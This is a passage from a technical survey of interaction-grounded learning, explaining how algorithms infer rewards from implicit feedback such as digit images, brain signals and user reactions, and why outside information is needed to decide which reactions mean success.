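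The schedule and the rate come from epoch-greedy, an earlier algorithm for contextual bandits that observes its rewards. In this analysis, hiding the reward adds the initial exploration and the division by Δψ but leaves the growth rate in T unchanged. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) later proved the same T^(2/3) rate under a weaker independence assumption, using algorithms that also begin with random actions. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 extension to sequences of decisions has a worse rate of T^(3/4).

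### The 2021 digit experiment

Xie and colleagues tested joint learning on the basic digit task, in which a handwritten 1 follows a correct guess and a 0 follows a wrong one. They compared it with supervised learning and with a contextual bandit, using the same kind of linear classifier for all three. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 runs of the batch version.

| Method | What it sees | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
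|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The correct digit | 90.62% | 1.02 |
| Contextual bandit | Whether the guess was right | 85.58% | 4.50 |
| Interaction-grounded learning | An image of a 0 or a 1 | 82.21% | 4.33 |

Performance fell by 3.4 percentage points when an image replaced the reward, less than the 5 points it fell when one guess per round replaced full labels. An online version of E2G, which explored for 4,000 rounds before it began to use its policies, also learned to recognize digits.

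These results show that the joint search can succeed on real images, but not that it does better than clustering, which also solves this task. An experiment on the ten tasks would distinguish the two methods, but the paper's accuracy figures are all for the basic task, so the case for joint learning on the ten tasks is only mathematical.

The mathematics also assumes that the learner finds the pair with the largest advantage, which was difficult in practice. An appendix to the 2021 paper reports that training was sensitive to its random starting point and could easily converge to the upside-down pair. Suppose training on the basic task begins with a decoder that scores zeros slightly above ones. Wrong guesses then look better than right ones, so training moves the policy towards wrong guesses. The policy now produces more zeros than random guessing does, so training raises the score for zeros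 further. Training ends with a policy that is always wrong and an advantage of 0.1. The correct pair has an advantage of 0.9, but training doesn't reach it because any small change to the upside-down policy or decoder lowers the advantage.

Xie and colleagues dealt with this problem partly by restarting training from a new random point whenever the estimated advantage stayed below a threshold. They gave the contextual bandit the same kind of restart. With enough data, a threshold slightly above 0.1 rules out the upside-down pair, but this usually took too much data for online learning. They therefore added a corrector to the decoder. Since most random guesses fail, the corrector swaps the decoder's outputs if the decoder scores more than half of the feedback from random guesses as success.

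The corrector relies on the same fact that lets a designer choose the smaller of two clusters in the basic task. In the ten tasks, that fact would help joint learning more than clustering, because joint learning has already sorted the digits into two groups before the corrector acts. In task 3, the upside-down decoder marks all nine failure digits, which make up 90 percent of the images, and swapping its outputs leaves only the threes. A clustering algorithm that finds ten equal groups does not reduce the problem to a choice between two.

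### Measuring independence directly

Full conditional independence can also serve as the training objective. If a decoder has correctly sorted the feedback into success and failure, the feedback within each group should carry no further information about what the learner saw or did. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* turns this condition into a method called variational information-based IGL (VI-IGL).

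The method uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), measures what remains once C is known. Let R_ψ be the decoded reward, drawn as 1 with the probability that the decoder outputs. VI-IGL looks for the decoder that minimizes

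I(y; x, a | R_ψ) − β · I(x, a; R_ψ),

where β is a positive number that the designer chooses. The quantity I(y; x, a | R_ψ) is the leftover information, the part of the link between feedback and context-action pairs that the decoded reward fails to explain. The quantity I(x, a; R_ψ) measures how closely the decoded reward itself depends on the context and action.

The leftover information can identify the success digit in the ten tasks. In task 3, the feedback from random guessing carries about 0.47 bits of information about the context and action, all of it from whether the guess was right. A decoder that marks threes accounts for all of this information, while one that marks sevens leaves about 0.45 bits unexplained.

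On its own, however, the leftover information can lead training astray, particularly when the decoder also takes the context and action as inputs. By an identity of information theory,

I(y; x, a | R_ψ) = I(y; R_ψ | x, a) − I(y; R_ψ) + I(y; x, a).

The last quantity doesn't depend on the decoder, so training can lower the left side by raising I(y; R_ψ), which ties the decoded reward more closely to the feedback, including any noise in it. Subtracting β · I(x, a; R_ψ) counters this by favouring a decoded reward that the context and action predict well, so an occasional corrupted image has less influence.

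For a decoder that reads only the feedback, the leftover information and I(x, a; R_ψ) always add up to the same total, so β doesn't change which decoder is best. But on the basic digit task without noise, VI-IGL's average accuracy over 16 runs rose from 55.7 percent with β = 0 to 81.6 percent with β = 10, about the same as E2G's 82.2 percent. Since the ideal decoder is the same, the gain must come from easier estimation and training. VI-IGL can't calculate mutual information between images exactly, so it trains two extra neural networks to estimate it while a third learns the decoder. Accuracy was only 69.7 percent at β = 5 and 72.7 percent at β = 20, and a designer who never sees rewards would have no accuracy figures to guide the choice of β.

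Like the two-stage method, VI-IGL finishes the decoder before it trains a policy, but it learns the decoder from contexts and actions as well as feedback. It then trains the policy with an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm. Learning in two stages therefore does not explain why clustering fails in the ten tasks. Swapping a decoder's outputs leaves both information measures unchanged, so VI-IGL also has to choose between a decoder and its opposite. It picks the one that gives random actions an average decoded reward below 0.5, which again assumes that random actions mostly fail.

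The main experiments added noise to the basic task by replacing some feedback images. In the simplest version, the replacement was a handwritten letter "t" after a right guess and "f" after a wrong one. In the other versions, the replacement was a digit calculated from the reward together with the guess, the digit in the context image, or both. These versions break full conditional independence. The table shows average accuracy over 16 runs when 10 or 30 percent of the images were replaced, with β = 10 for VI-IGL.

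| Replacement image depends on | VI-IGL, 10% replaced | E2G, 10% replaced | VI-IGL, 30% replaced | E2G, 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.0% | 25.0% | 57.8% | 16.8% |
| Reward and action | 73.6% | 21.6% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| Reward and context | 72.1% | 15.4% | 51.4% | 24.6% |
| Reward, context and action | 65.2% | 20.6% | 50.3% | 18.5% |

VI-IGL did much better than E2G in every noisy setting, though its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 10 to 24 points. The benefit of a positive β mostly disappeared at the highest noise level, where β = 0 scored within a point of β = 10 for three of the four kinds of noise.

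E2G's accuracy of 25 percent suggests that training often failed to find a good policy, as it had in the 2021 experiments before Xie and colleagues added restarts and the corrector. The records still contained enough information to find one. The letters depend only on the reward, so full conditional independence still holds. With 10 percent of the images replaced, a decoder that recognizes ones and ignores the letters has a slope of 0.9. Paired with a perfect policy, it has an advantage of 0.81, far above the 0.1 that an upside-down pair can reach. The paper's explanation for the collapse, that feedback no longer separates success from failure well enough for the 2021 guarantee to apply, therefore doesn't hold for the letters.

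## Weaker independence assumptions: feedback that also depends on the action or the user

The 2021 joint learning method needs feedback that depends only on the reward. Many real reactions don't meet this condition; two housemates, for example, may use the same sound to mean opposite things. Later methods let the feedback also depend on the action, or on the context, which includes who the user is. The table shows what each assumption permits for the smart speaker.

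| Feedback may depend on | Example it permits | Example it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Everyone hums when pleased and clicks when annoyed | Both examples below |
| Reward and action | Everyone hums along to music, and hums louder when pleased | Housemates who use opposite sounds |
| Reward and context | One housemate hums when pleased, the other when annoyed | A listener who hums along to disliked music |

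### When the feedback contains the action

Brain signals often contain the action. Suppose a person imagines a number and a program displays its guess. A recording from the parietal cortex, a brain region involved in processing numbers, may reflect both the number on the screen and the person's judgement of whether it matches. In their 2022 paper, Xie and colleagues therefore allowed the feedback to depend on the action as well as the reward, but not otherwise on the context:

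P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | a, r).

A small example in the paper shows how the 2021 method fails under this assumption. The context is a number from 1 to 10, with all ten equally likely, and the action is a guess at it. The reward is 1 if the guess is right, and the feedback is

y = (a + r) mod 10,

which is the last digit of a + r. A wrong guess of 3 produces a 3, and a right guess of 3 produces a 4. Anyone who knows the guess can work out the reward from the feedback. The digit alone reveals nothing, because a 4 follows both a right guess of 3 and a wrong guess of 4.

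The 2021 method's decoder takes only the digit as input. The best policy always guesses right, so it produces every digit equally often. Random guessing does too, so the best policy has a decoded advantage of 0 under every decoder. A policy that always guesses 1 is usually wrong, so it produces a 1 in nine rounds out of ten, compared with one round in ten for random guessing. Its advantage is therefore 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 under a decoder that outputs 1 for the digit 1 and 0 for any other digit. Xie and colleagues put this advantage at 0.9, but their calculation counts all the policy's guesses as right. With either figure, the 2021 method ranks a policy that is right a tenth of the time above one that is always right.

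Letting the decoder also read the action doesn't fix this. A decoder that outputs 1 whenever the guess is 1 gives the constant policy an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The correct decoder gives the best policy the same advantage, so a search that compares advantages cannot identify the right pair.

### A separate decoder for each action

Xie and colleagues solved this problem by analysing the rounds for each action separately. Among the rounds in which the speaker played music, the choice of programme can't explain differences in the owner's humming. If her humming still varies with the time of day, then under the assumption, music must please her more at some times than at others.

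For each action, the method trains two functions. The predictor f(x) estimates from the context whether the action will succeed, and the decoder ψ(y) estimates from the feedback whether it did. The two should agree, but they would also agree if both always output 0. The method therefore creates mismatched pairs by combining the context of one round with the feedback from another round that had the same action. Training minimizes the contrastive objective

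E[(f(x) − ψ(y))²] on real pairs − E[(f(x) − ψ(y))²] on mismatched pairs.

The squared terms have the same averages in both halves and cancel, which leaves −2 times the covariance between f(x) and ψ(y). Under the assumption, this covariance equals

ρ(1 − ρ) · (f₁ − f₀) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

Here ρ is the action's success rate, f₁ and f₀ are the predictor's average outputs in successful and failed rounds, and ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the decoder's average outputs in those rounds. As in the 2021 product formula, the predictor affects one factor and the decoder affects another, which is the last factor here and equals the decoder's slope for this action.

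In the number example, for rounds with a guess of 3, a predictor that outputs 1 when the context is 3 and a decoder that outputs 1 when the feedback is 4 have a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.09. No other pair has a higher covariance, but reversing both outputs gives the same value. The method resolves this sign ambiguity for each action by assuming that the action mostly fails when the learner chooses at random.

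The method works only if each action succeeds more often in some contexts than in others. If the owner enjoyed the news half the time at every hour, the time of day would not help predict whether she enjoyed it. Then f₁ would equal f₀, and every decoder for the news would have a covariance of zero.

Analysing each action separately also takes more data. If one of the K actions is right in each context, an action succeeds in about 1/K of its own rounds, so ρ(1 − ρ) is about 1/K. Measuring a covariance K times smaller takes about K² times as many rounds per action. Each action appears in only about 1/K of random rounds, so the data requirement in the paper's guarantee grows with K³.

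### Tests of action-dependent feedback

The largest test used 271 data sets from OpenML, a public collection of classification problems. The context was an example's features, the action was a guess at its class, and the feedback was a pair of numbers, the guess and the reward. The learner had to discover which number was the reward and what its values meant. All the methods used linear models. The table gives average accuracy.

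| Data sets | Best constant guess | 2021 method | Separate decoders | Observed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 271 | 25.28% | 15.65% | 35.74% | 57.98% |
| The 83 with at least 70,000 examples | 22.57% | 11.91% | 50.11% | 58.41% |

The 2021 method did worse than a program that always guesses the most common class. Separate decoders more than doubled its accuracy and came much closer to the results with observed rewards on the larger data sets. The gap was also smaller on the larger of two data sets with 26 classes each. With 20,000 examples, accuracy was 11.40 percent for separate decoders and 53.90 percent for observed rewards. With a million examples, it was 33.08 and 41.96 percent.

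In a further experiment, the learner made a guess a and then saw an image of a handwritten digit equal to (a + 6r − 3) mod 10, where r was 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong guess of 5 produced a 2 and a right guess of 5 produced an 8, but a wrong guess of 1 also produced an 8. Under random guessing, an algorithm that clustered these images perfectly would find ten groups of about the same size, each containing both successes and failures. The 2021 method was right 9.18 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Separate decoders reached 83.63 percent, and a learner that observed the rewards reached 87.64 percent. When the researchers removed the action from the feedback, both methods that did not observe rewards scored about 86.1 percent, so using the weaker assumption made almost no difference to accuracy in this case.

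Xie and colleagues also simulated the number-guessing task with brain signals, using software based on real functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings. In each of 666 trials, a simulated person imagined a 7, 8 or 9, saw the program's guess and judged it. The context was the brain activity during imagination, recorded as 64 numbers, and the feedback was a weighted average of the activity during perception and judgement. Separate decoders reached 89.10 percent accuracy with 1 percent noise in the feedback, 76.60 percent with 5 percent and 64.25 percent with 10 percent. The 2021 method stayed at about 33 percent, which is chance for three numbers. Because the researchers mixed the signals themselves, their independence assumption held by design. In a real brain, activity from imagining the number might carry over into the feedback, which would violate the assumption.

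### Inferring the action from the reaction

A separate decoder for each programme doesn't help when housemates use opposite sounds, because both housemates react to every programme. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, studied this problem in recommender systems, which choose content such as news or images for each user. They assumed that each user reacts in a consistent way to all content:

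P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | x, r).

The method trains a model to guess, from the context and the user's reaction, which action the learner took. The paper calls this inverse kinematics, a term borrowed from robotics. Under the assumption, an action influences the reaction only through the reward, so a hum helps the model guess which programme was playing only if it reveals whether the listener was pleased.

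Bayes' rule makes this precise. The probability of action a, given the context and the feedback, is

P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) · P(y | x, a) / P(y | x).

The feedback after an action is a mixture of the feedback after success and the feedback after failure. Since the action has no other influence on it,

P(y | x, a) = Σᵣ P(y | x, r) · P(r | x, a),

where the sum covers r = 1 and r = 0. Bayes' rule also gives P(y | x, r) = P(r | x, y) · P(y | x) / P(r | x). Substituting both expressions into the first equation leaves

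P(a | x, y) = Σᵣ P(r | x, y) · [P(r | x, a) · P(a | x) / P(r | x)].

The quantity in brackets is P(a | x, r), the probability that the learner took action a in a round with context x and reward r. The other factor, P(r | x, y), is an ideal reward decoder. So the model's prediction combines a decoder with a description of which actions succeed in each context.

Suppose a speaker picks among five programmes at random and exactly one suits each listener at each time of day. Before the reaction, each programme has a probability of 0.2 of being the one played. If the reaction shows success, the speaker must have played the suitable programme, so that programme's probability rises to 1. If the reaction shows failure, the speaker could have played any of the other four, so each of those has a probability of 0.25. Maghakian and colleagues decode a round as a success when the probability of the programme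 played is more than twice its starting value, which here means above 0.4.

The factor of two comes from assuming that random actions fail more than half the time in every context. After a failure, the probability of the chosen action is

P(r = 0 | x, a) · P(a | x) / P(r = 0 | x).

The first factor is at most 1 and the denominator is more than 0.5, so a failure can never more than double the probability.

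The method learns what a hum means for each user, not what it means in general. If one housemate hums when pleased and the other clicks, the model learns that her hums and his clicks both point to a suitable programme. How common a reaction is doesn't matter. If a listener hums after everything, all five probabilities stay at 0.2.

The method would give the wrong result for a listener who hums along to music she dislikes. If she hums only during music, her hum raises the probability that the speaker played music to 1, so the method would count the music as a success even though it annoyed her. Maghakian and colleagues recognize that reactions can depend on content. They describe the problem as intractable when feedback may depend on the user and the content in any way, but suggest that a restricted form of joint dependence might be manageable.

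The threshold calculation also assumes that a reaction reveals the reward with certainty. In the five-programme example, a sound that means success only three times in ten would give the suitable programme a probability of 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the method would miss the successes that followed this sound. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues report in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, a shorter paper from the same year, that production data contain accidental reactions of every kind, so real users' reactions are ambiguous too. They leave the theory for that case to future work.

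### Personalised rewards in simulation and production

The first test in Maghakian and colleagues' longer paper turned Covertype, a data set about types of forest, into a guessing task. After each guess, one of 100 simulated users replied with one of 100 words, half of them good and half bad. Half the users gave good words for right guesses and bad words for wrong ones, and the other half did the opposite. If both kinds of user see right guesses equally often, every word is as likely after a right guess as after a wrong one, so a decoder that uses only the word has a slope of zero. The inverse kinematics model learned to place each user and word on a two-dimensional map. By the end of training, the users had separated cleanly into two groups, and so had the words.

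The next test concerned news on Facebook, which once counted an emoji reaction as five likes and later prioritised comments. The researchers used 2016 posts by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and The New York Times, and treated each outlet's readers as a separate kind of user. They compared their personalised method with contextual bandits that used emoji reactions or comments as the reward. Readers of CBS News and CNN often used emojis to express dissatisfaction, so the emoji bandit chose posts that displeased them. The comment bandit worked for CBS News readers but significantly increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and The New York Times. The personalised method, in a version that distinguishes indifference from dislike and treated "angry" as a negative signal, performed consistently for all five groups.

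The experiment used real posts but simulated the readers' reactions. The researchers estimated how each group would receive a post, then drew a reaction from fixed probabilities that depended only on the group and that estimate, so the method's assumption held automatically. The results are therefore better evidence of the danger of using one reward for everyone than of how the method would handle real readers.

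The last test used millions of interactions from an image recommendation system with hundreds of millions of users. Nobody knew how satisfied the users truly were, so the researchers compared clicks, likes and dislikes with those of the existing system, which used a reward engineers had designed by hand. In the table, 1 means no change from that system, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

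| Method | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, two reward levels | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
| Personalised, three reward levels | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |

With two reward levels, the method increased dislikes by about a third. It detects reactions that depend strongly on the action, and some images provoke dislikes just as reliably as others provoke likes. With three levels and some help in recognizing negative reactions, the method did about as well as the engineers' reward, since all three of its intervals include 1. In a separate comparison on data from other dates, its relative dislike rate was 0.918, compared with 1.311 for a bandit trained on clicks. The personalised method also received slightly more clicks than the bandit, at 1.010 compared with 0.979.

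These are the strongest results for personalised IGL because the users were real. They also show that the method needed some information about what at least one reaction meant.

### Replacing the hard threshold with a ramp

Maghakian and colleagues did not prove how quickly their method learns. Zhang and colleagues supplied a guarantee in 2024, after changing the threshold.

A learner has only a model's estimate of the probability of an action given the feedback. Suppose the true probability is 0.41, the model estimates 0.39, and the threshold is 0.4. The decoded reward is then 0 instead of 1, so an error of 0.02 in the model causes an error of 1 in the reward. More data makes the model's errors smaller, but if many probabilities lie close to the threshold, small errors can still reverse many rewards.

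The 2024 method replaces the jump with a ramp. For example, the decoded reward could be 0 below 0.3 and 1 above 0.4, with a straight line in between. An estimate of 0.39 then gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 0. If the ramp has width σ, an error of e in the probability changes the reward by at most e/σ.

Zhang and colleagues also extended the method to actions that succeed only some of the time. Suppose that for a particular listener and time of day, the best of five programmes succeeds 90 percent of the time, another succeeds 20 percent of the time, and the rest never do. The success rates add up to 1.1. If the speaker picks at random and the feedback indicates a success, the probability that it picked the best programme is 0.9/1.1, about 0.82, and the probability that it picked the second is 0.2/1.1, about 0.18. If the feedback indicates a failure, no programme has a probability above 1/(5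 − 1.1), about 0.26.

With the ramp from 0.3 to 0.4, the decoder records every success of the best programme, misses every success of the second one, and never counts a failure as a success. It therefore underestimates the second programme, but the best policy still has the highest decoded value, because its value is exact and no other policy's value is overestimated. The paper proves that this works whenever, in every context, the success rates add up to less than half the number of actions and the best action succeeds often enough to stand out.

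The resulting regret is at most proportional to

(K · T / σ)^(2/3),

apart from a logarithmic term. A narrower ramp is more sensitive to errors and therefore costs more. Making it eight times narrower multiplies this bound by four. The ramp has to fit between the highest probability after a failure and the probability after a success of the best action, so it must be narrow when the two are close together.

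A digit experiment tested the method with feedback that depended on the context. After a right guess, the learner saw a picture of the digit that comes after the one in the context. After a wrong guess, it saw the previous digit. A 7 therefore meant success if the context was a 6 and failure if it was an 8. The experiment compared two ways of learning a policy over 60,000 rounds. One learned only from random actions. The other learned the decoder from 5,000 rounds of random actions, then kept improving its policy as it acted. It usually chose the action that looked best, and the worse another action looked, the less often it tried it. The table shows average accuracy over four runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

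| How the policy learned | Hard threshold | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| From random actions only | 72.6% (1.5) | 75.9% (4.9) |
| While acting | 89.4% (4.0) | 90.3% (3.7) |

Continuing to learn while acting made a large difference. The ramp's advantage was small compared with the variation between runs, so the case for it is mainly mathematical.

Zhang and colleagues also tested typed replies. They took 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For each question, a language model with 32 billion parameters wrote one good answer, and a much smaller model wrote four bad ones. The learner chose one of the five answers and saw only a reply to it. The average true reward rose during training, and the decoded reward stayed below it, as the theory predicts.

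The larger model, rather than people, wrote the replies after the researchers told it whether the user was satisfied. It also saw the answer, so its replies could mention what the answer said. A complaint that quotes a bad answer reveals which answer the learner chose, and could make a failure look like a success. The decoded reward stayed below the true reward on average, so such mistakes weren't frequent enough to inflate the results.

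For the decoder, the researchers used a pretrained language model and asked it whether the user's feedback was consistent with the answer. The model could already recognize thanks and complaints, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar kinds of reaction.

### Learning over several steps

Zhang and colleagues' 2026 extension to sequences of decisions also uses inverse kinematics. At each step, the learner is in a state, such as the conversation so far, and its action influences the next state. The paper assumes the single reaction at the end depends only on the context, the final state and whether the outcome was a success, not on the last action or the path to that state.

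The learner can decode reactions in a final state only if it reaches that state often enough, so the algorithm starts by learning how to get there:

1. For each possible final state, learn a policy that reaches it as often as possible. Ignore states that even these policies rarely reach.
2. Return to each remaining state many times, choose the last action at random, and record the reactions. Train an inverse kinematics model for that state.
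3. Convert the model's probabilities into rewards with a ramp. If the reactions reveal nothing about the action, use a reward that the designer has set for such states.
4. Learn a policy for the whole sequence from the decoded rewards, while estimating how actions lead from one state to another.

The regret bound grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3) because reaching the final states takes extra exploration. Suppose the learner ignores states that it can reach in less than a fraction ε of episodes and records N reactions in each of the others. Up to constant factors, recording the reactions adds up to N/ε episodes of regret, ignoring the rarest states adds up to Tε over all T episodes, and errors in the decoder add about T/√N. Setting N = T^(1/2) and ε = T^(−1/4) makes all three terms equal to T^(3/4). In the one-step case, the learner has no states to reach and only has to balance N against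 T/√N, which gives T^(2/3). If T grows 10,000-fold, the bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth with several steps and to about a twentieth with one.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on about 3,700 restaurant and cinema bookings. The learner chose a question to ask the customer and then chose one of five bookings, only one of which was correct. After training, it earned an average reward of 0.95 out of a possible 1. However, a language model simulated the customers, and the decoder again started as a pretrained language model. The researchers also replaced the first stage of the algorithm with random exploration for 500 requests, because treating every dialogue history as a separate state would have produced far too many states. The result is encouraging for inverse kinematics in short conversations, but the experiment didn't test the complete algorithm or its guarantee.

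Their synthetic task did follow the full procedure, and it shows why clean clusters can mislead. Each episode has three steps, with the same five actions available at each. The first of these actions is always the best choice. At each of the first two steps, that action keeps the learner in a good state with probability 0.9, while each of the others does so with probability 0.1. At the last step, if the learner is still in a good state, the best action succeeds with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An episode always fails once the learner enters a bad state, so the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.

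The feedback is either 0 or 1. In 70 percent of episodes, 1 means success, and in the other 30 percent it means failure. The learner observes which kind of context it is in but is not told that the meaning changes.

A clustering algorithm would separate the zeros from the ones without error. Under random actions, the learner succeeds in about 2 percent of episodes, but about 31 percent of the signals are ones. Most of these ones come from failures in the contexts where 1 means failure. A designer who marked the smaller group as success would choose the ones. A perfect learning algorithm would then try to produce a 1 in every context. It would find the best policy in 70 percent of episodes and the worst policy in the rest, so its true success rate would be about 0.51. Its decoded success rate would be about 0.81, higher than any policy can truly achieve. Marking the zeros as success instead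 would lower the true rate to about 0.22.

The 2021 objective would also favour marking the ones if its decoder read only the signal. Inverse kinematics avoids this mistake by learning, in each context, what the signal reveals about the last action. In a good final state, the first action has probability of about 0.69 after a success, and no action has probability above 0.25 after a failure, whether a 1 or a 0 means success in that context. The decoder therefore gives the two signals opposite meanings in the two contexts. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the average reward after 40,000 episodes of policy learning was about 0.7, close to the best possible 0.729.

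A designer who suspected that the meaning changed could cluster the signals in each context separately. Marking the smaller group as success would then work in this task, because random actions usually fail in both contexts. This is impractical when contexts rarely repeat. In the 2024 digit experiment, almost every context was a new image with a single reaction, so there was nothing to cluster within it. Inverse kinematics could still learn from those rounds because its model uses what it learns from one image to interpret reactions to similar images.

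## The case for outside information: deciding which group of feedback means success

To decide which reactions mean success, joint learning, separate decoders and inverse kinematics all rely on the fact that random actions usually fail. The designer supplies this fact, because no record of contexts, actions and reactions contains it. This observation is the starting point for the view that a learner always needs information from outside the data to establish what counts as success, whichever algorithm it runs and however long it runs.

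### Two proofs that records are not enough

Xie and colleagues gave two proofs in 2022 that support this view. The first uses the earlier example, where the feedback only repeats the context and the action. Suppose the smart speaker's only feedback is a log entry such as "evening, music". An owner who wants news in the morning and music in the evening produces the same log as one who wants the opposite. A policy that pleases the first owner a fraction v of the time pleases the second 1 − v of the time. Every algorithm therefore averages one half across the two owners, and can serve one perfectly only by failing the other every time.

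In this proof, the log entry depends directly on both the context and the action, which all the independence assumptions in interaction-grounded learning rule out. The proof therefore doesn't apply when one of those assumptions holds, and a supporter of interaction could reply that independence is all a learner needs.

The second proof closes that way out. Suppose the owner hums on 90 of 100 mornings when the speaker plays the news. Perhaps she hums only when pleased, and the news pleased her on 90 mornings. Or perhaps she hums only when annoyed, and the news annoyed her on 90 mornings. In general, let R(x, a) be the probability that action a succeeds in context x, and let p₁ and p₀ be the distributions of feedback after success and failure. The learner observes

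P(y | x, a) = R(x, a) · p₁(y) + (1 − R(x, a)) · p₀(y).

Replacing R with 1 − R everywhere and exchanging p₁ with p₀ swaps the two terms but leaves their sum unchanged for every context, action and reaction. In the resulting task, the original task's best policy is the worst. (The paper's wording exchanges only the rewards, but the records match only if the feedback for each reward is exchanged too.) Feedback depends only on the reward in both tasks, so even full conditional independence can't distinguish them.

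Weaker independence assumptions make the ambiguity worse. If feedback depends only on the reward, the designer has to settle only one sign for the whole task. If it may also depend on the action, the exchange can be made separately for each action, so with ten programmes, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tasks produce identical records. If it may depend on the context, as Maghakian and colleagues point out, the exchange can be made separately in each context, so knowing what one listener's hum means doesn't settle what another's means.

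### Assuming that random actions usually fail

In 2021, Xie and colleagues distinguished the correct policy and decoder from the reversed pair by comparing policies with random guessing. In the ten tasks, the correct pair has an advantage of 0.9, while the reversed pair has only 0.1.

The same arithmetic shows where the rule fails. Suppose m of K actions succeed in every context and the decoder is perfect. Random choice succeeds with probability m/K, so the correct pair has an advantage of 1 − m/K and the reversed pair has an advantage of m/K.

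| Actions available | Actions that succeed | Advantage of correct pair | Advantage of reversed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With two actions the pairs tie. The 2021 condition requires

(V(π*) − V(π_bad)) · Δψ > V(π_bad),

where Δψ is the slope of the best decoder and the right side is the most that a reversed pair could score. Random choice between two actions earns at least half of what the best policy earns, so the left side can never exceed the right. With three actions, one of which succeeds, the condition holds if the slope is above 0.5. With ten, a slope above 0.11 is enough.

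The last row of the table is worse than a tie because the learner settles on annoying the owner. She would enjoy six of the ten programmes, so random choice pleases her more often than it annoys her. Annoying her every time is therefore a bigger departure from random choice than pleasing her every time, and the learner picks the bigger departure. More data makes this outcome more certain.

The assumption that success is rare suits a program that guesses digits much better than a chatbot that picks at random from five competent answers. Logs from a system already in use raise a similar difficulty, because the system mostly chooses well. Maghakian and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the rounds to imitate random choice. If a system shows one of five images 80 percent of the time, each round with that image counts as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of a round, and each round with an image it shows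 5 percent of the time counts as four. The correction helps only if a random choice among the five would usually fail.

The condition in Xie and colleagues' 2022 paper is more flexible. For each action, the designer names a baseline policy that takes the action reasonably often, and knows whether the action then succeeds clearly less or clearly more than half the time. Suppose the speaker can play only news or music, and exactly one of them suits the owner at any hour. Random choice succeeds half the time, so comparing policies with it can't show which group of feedback means success. But a manufacturer might know that news suits people at only three hours in ten. Under random choice, news then mostly fails and music mostly succeeds, so the larger group of feedback means failure for news and success for music.

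The designer has to know whether the baseline policy succeeds more or less than half the time. A policy that always succeeds or always fails is useless as a baseline if nobody knows which. When the designer does know, and the decoder is perfect, about 10 rounds are enough to identify the success group with 95 percent confidence if the baseline action succeeds 10 percent of the time. An action that succeeds 45 percent of the time may need about 600 rounds.

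### When liking and disliking are both rare

A failure rate separates common outcomes from uncommon ones, which is enough when only success is uncommon. But users of a recommender system ignore most of what it shows them, so liking and disliking are both rare. This is why Maghakian and colleagues' two-level learner sometimes maximized plainly negative reactions in production.

They therefore used three rewards: 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. Swapping 1 and −1, along with the reactions that accompany them, changes none of the records and leaves indifference equally common, so a rule based on rarity can't distinguish the two versions. The designer has to supply a signal that follows dissatisfaction at least sometimes and never follows satisfaction. A dislike button is an obvious candidate.

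The signal doesn't have to catch every disappointed user. Let α be the share of dissatisfied users who give it. When the inverse kinematics model detects a strong reaction, the decoder outputs −1/α if the negative signal is present and 1 if it is absent. Suppose a fifth of dissatisfied users press "dislike" and the rest skip to the next item. An image that displeases everyone then has an average decoded reward of

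0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2,

which is below the 0 for an image that everyone ignores. Without the extra weight, the average would be 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, and the image would look like a success. The designer has to guess α, and too high a guess brings the problem back. With a guess of 0.5, the same image averages 0.4.

In the paper's simulation, which used these proportions, the two-level learner swung between pleasing and displeasing its users. The three-level learner converged quickly and never optimized for dissatisfaction, even though four out of five dissatisfied users gave only the ambiguous skip. When the researchers made dislikes rarer, learning took longer but still succeeded. Given the meaning of one reaction, the learner could thus infer the others, at least with simulated users whose reactions each belonged to exactly one reward level.

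### States where the designer must supply a number

In longer interactions, the designer may have to supply a number as well as say which group of feedback means success. One example is the states that Zhang and colleagues describe, where every action earns the same expected reward, c. Suppose a chatbot can steer a conversation to one of two states. In the first, the best of five answers satisfies the user 60 percent of the time and the others rarely do. In the second, every answer satisfies the user with probability c.

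Inverse kinematics can decode the reactions at the first place, but the same reactions may mean something different at the second. The chatbot should steer towards the second place only if c is above 0.6, and no number of conversations will reveal whether it is.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm can at least detect such a state, because a reaction there barely changes any action's probability. Under their formula, the decoder in the synthetic task with five actions treats a reaction as uninformative if every action's probability is within about 0.09 of 0.2.

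Setting c = 0, as they suggest, suits a chatbot that has no useful answers left, but it would be a mistake when the user's problem is already solved and any polite answer will please them. The theorem uses one value of c for all uninformative states, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that can end up in both situations.

### Average labels for groups of reactions

Designers often know more than a failure rate. In *Weakly Supervised Clustering*, Wager, Blocker and Cardin (2015) consider a search company that wants to know which clicks left people satisfied. Searchers don't report this, but human raters can judge the search results. The company therefore has a rough satisfaction rate for all the clicks on each result, but no label for any single click.

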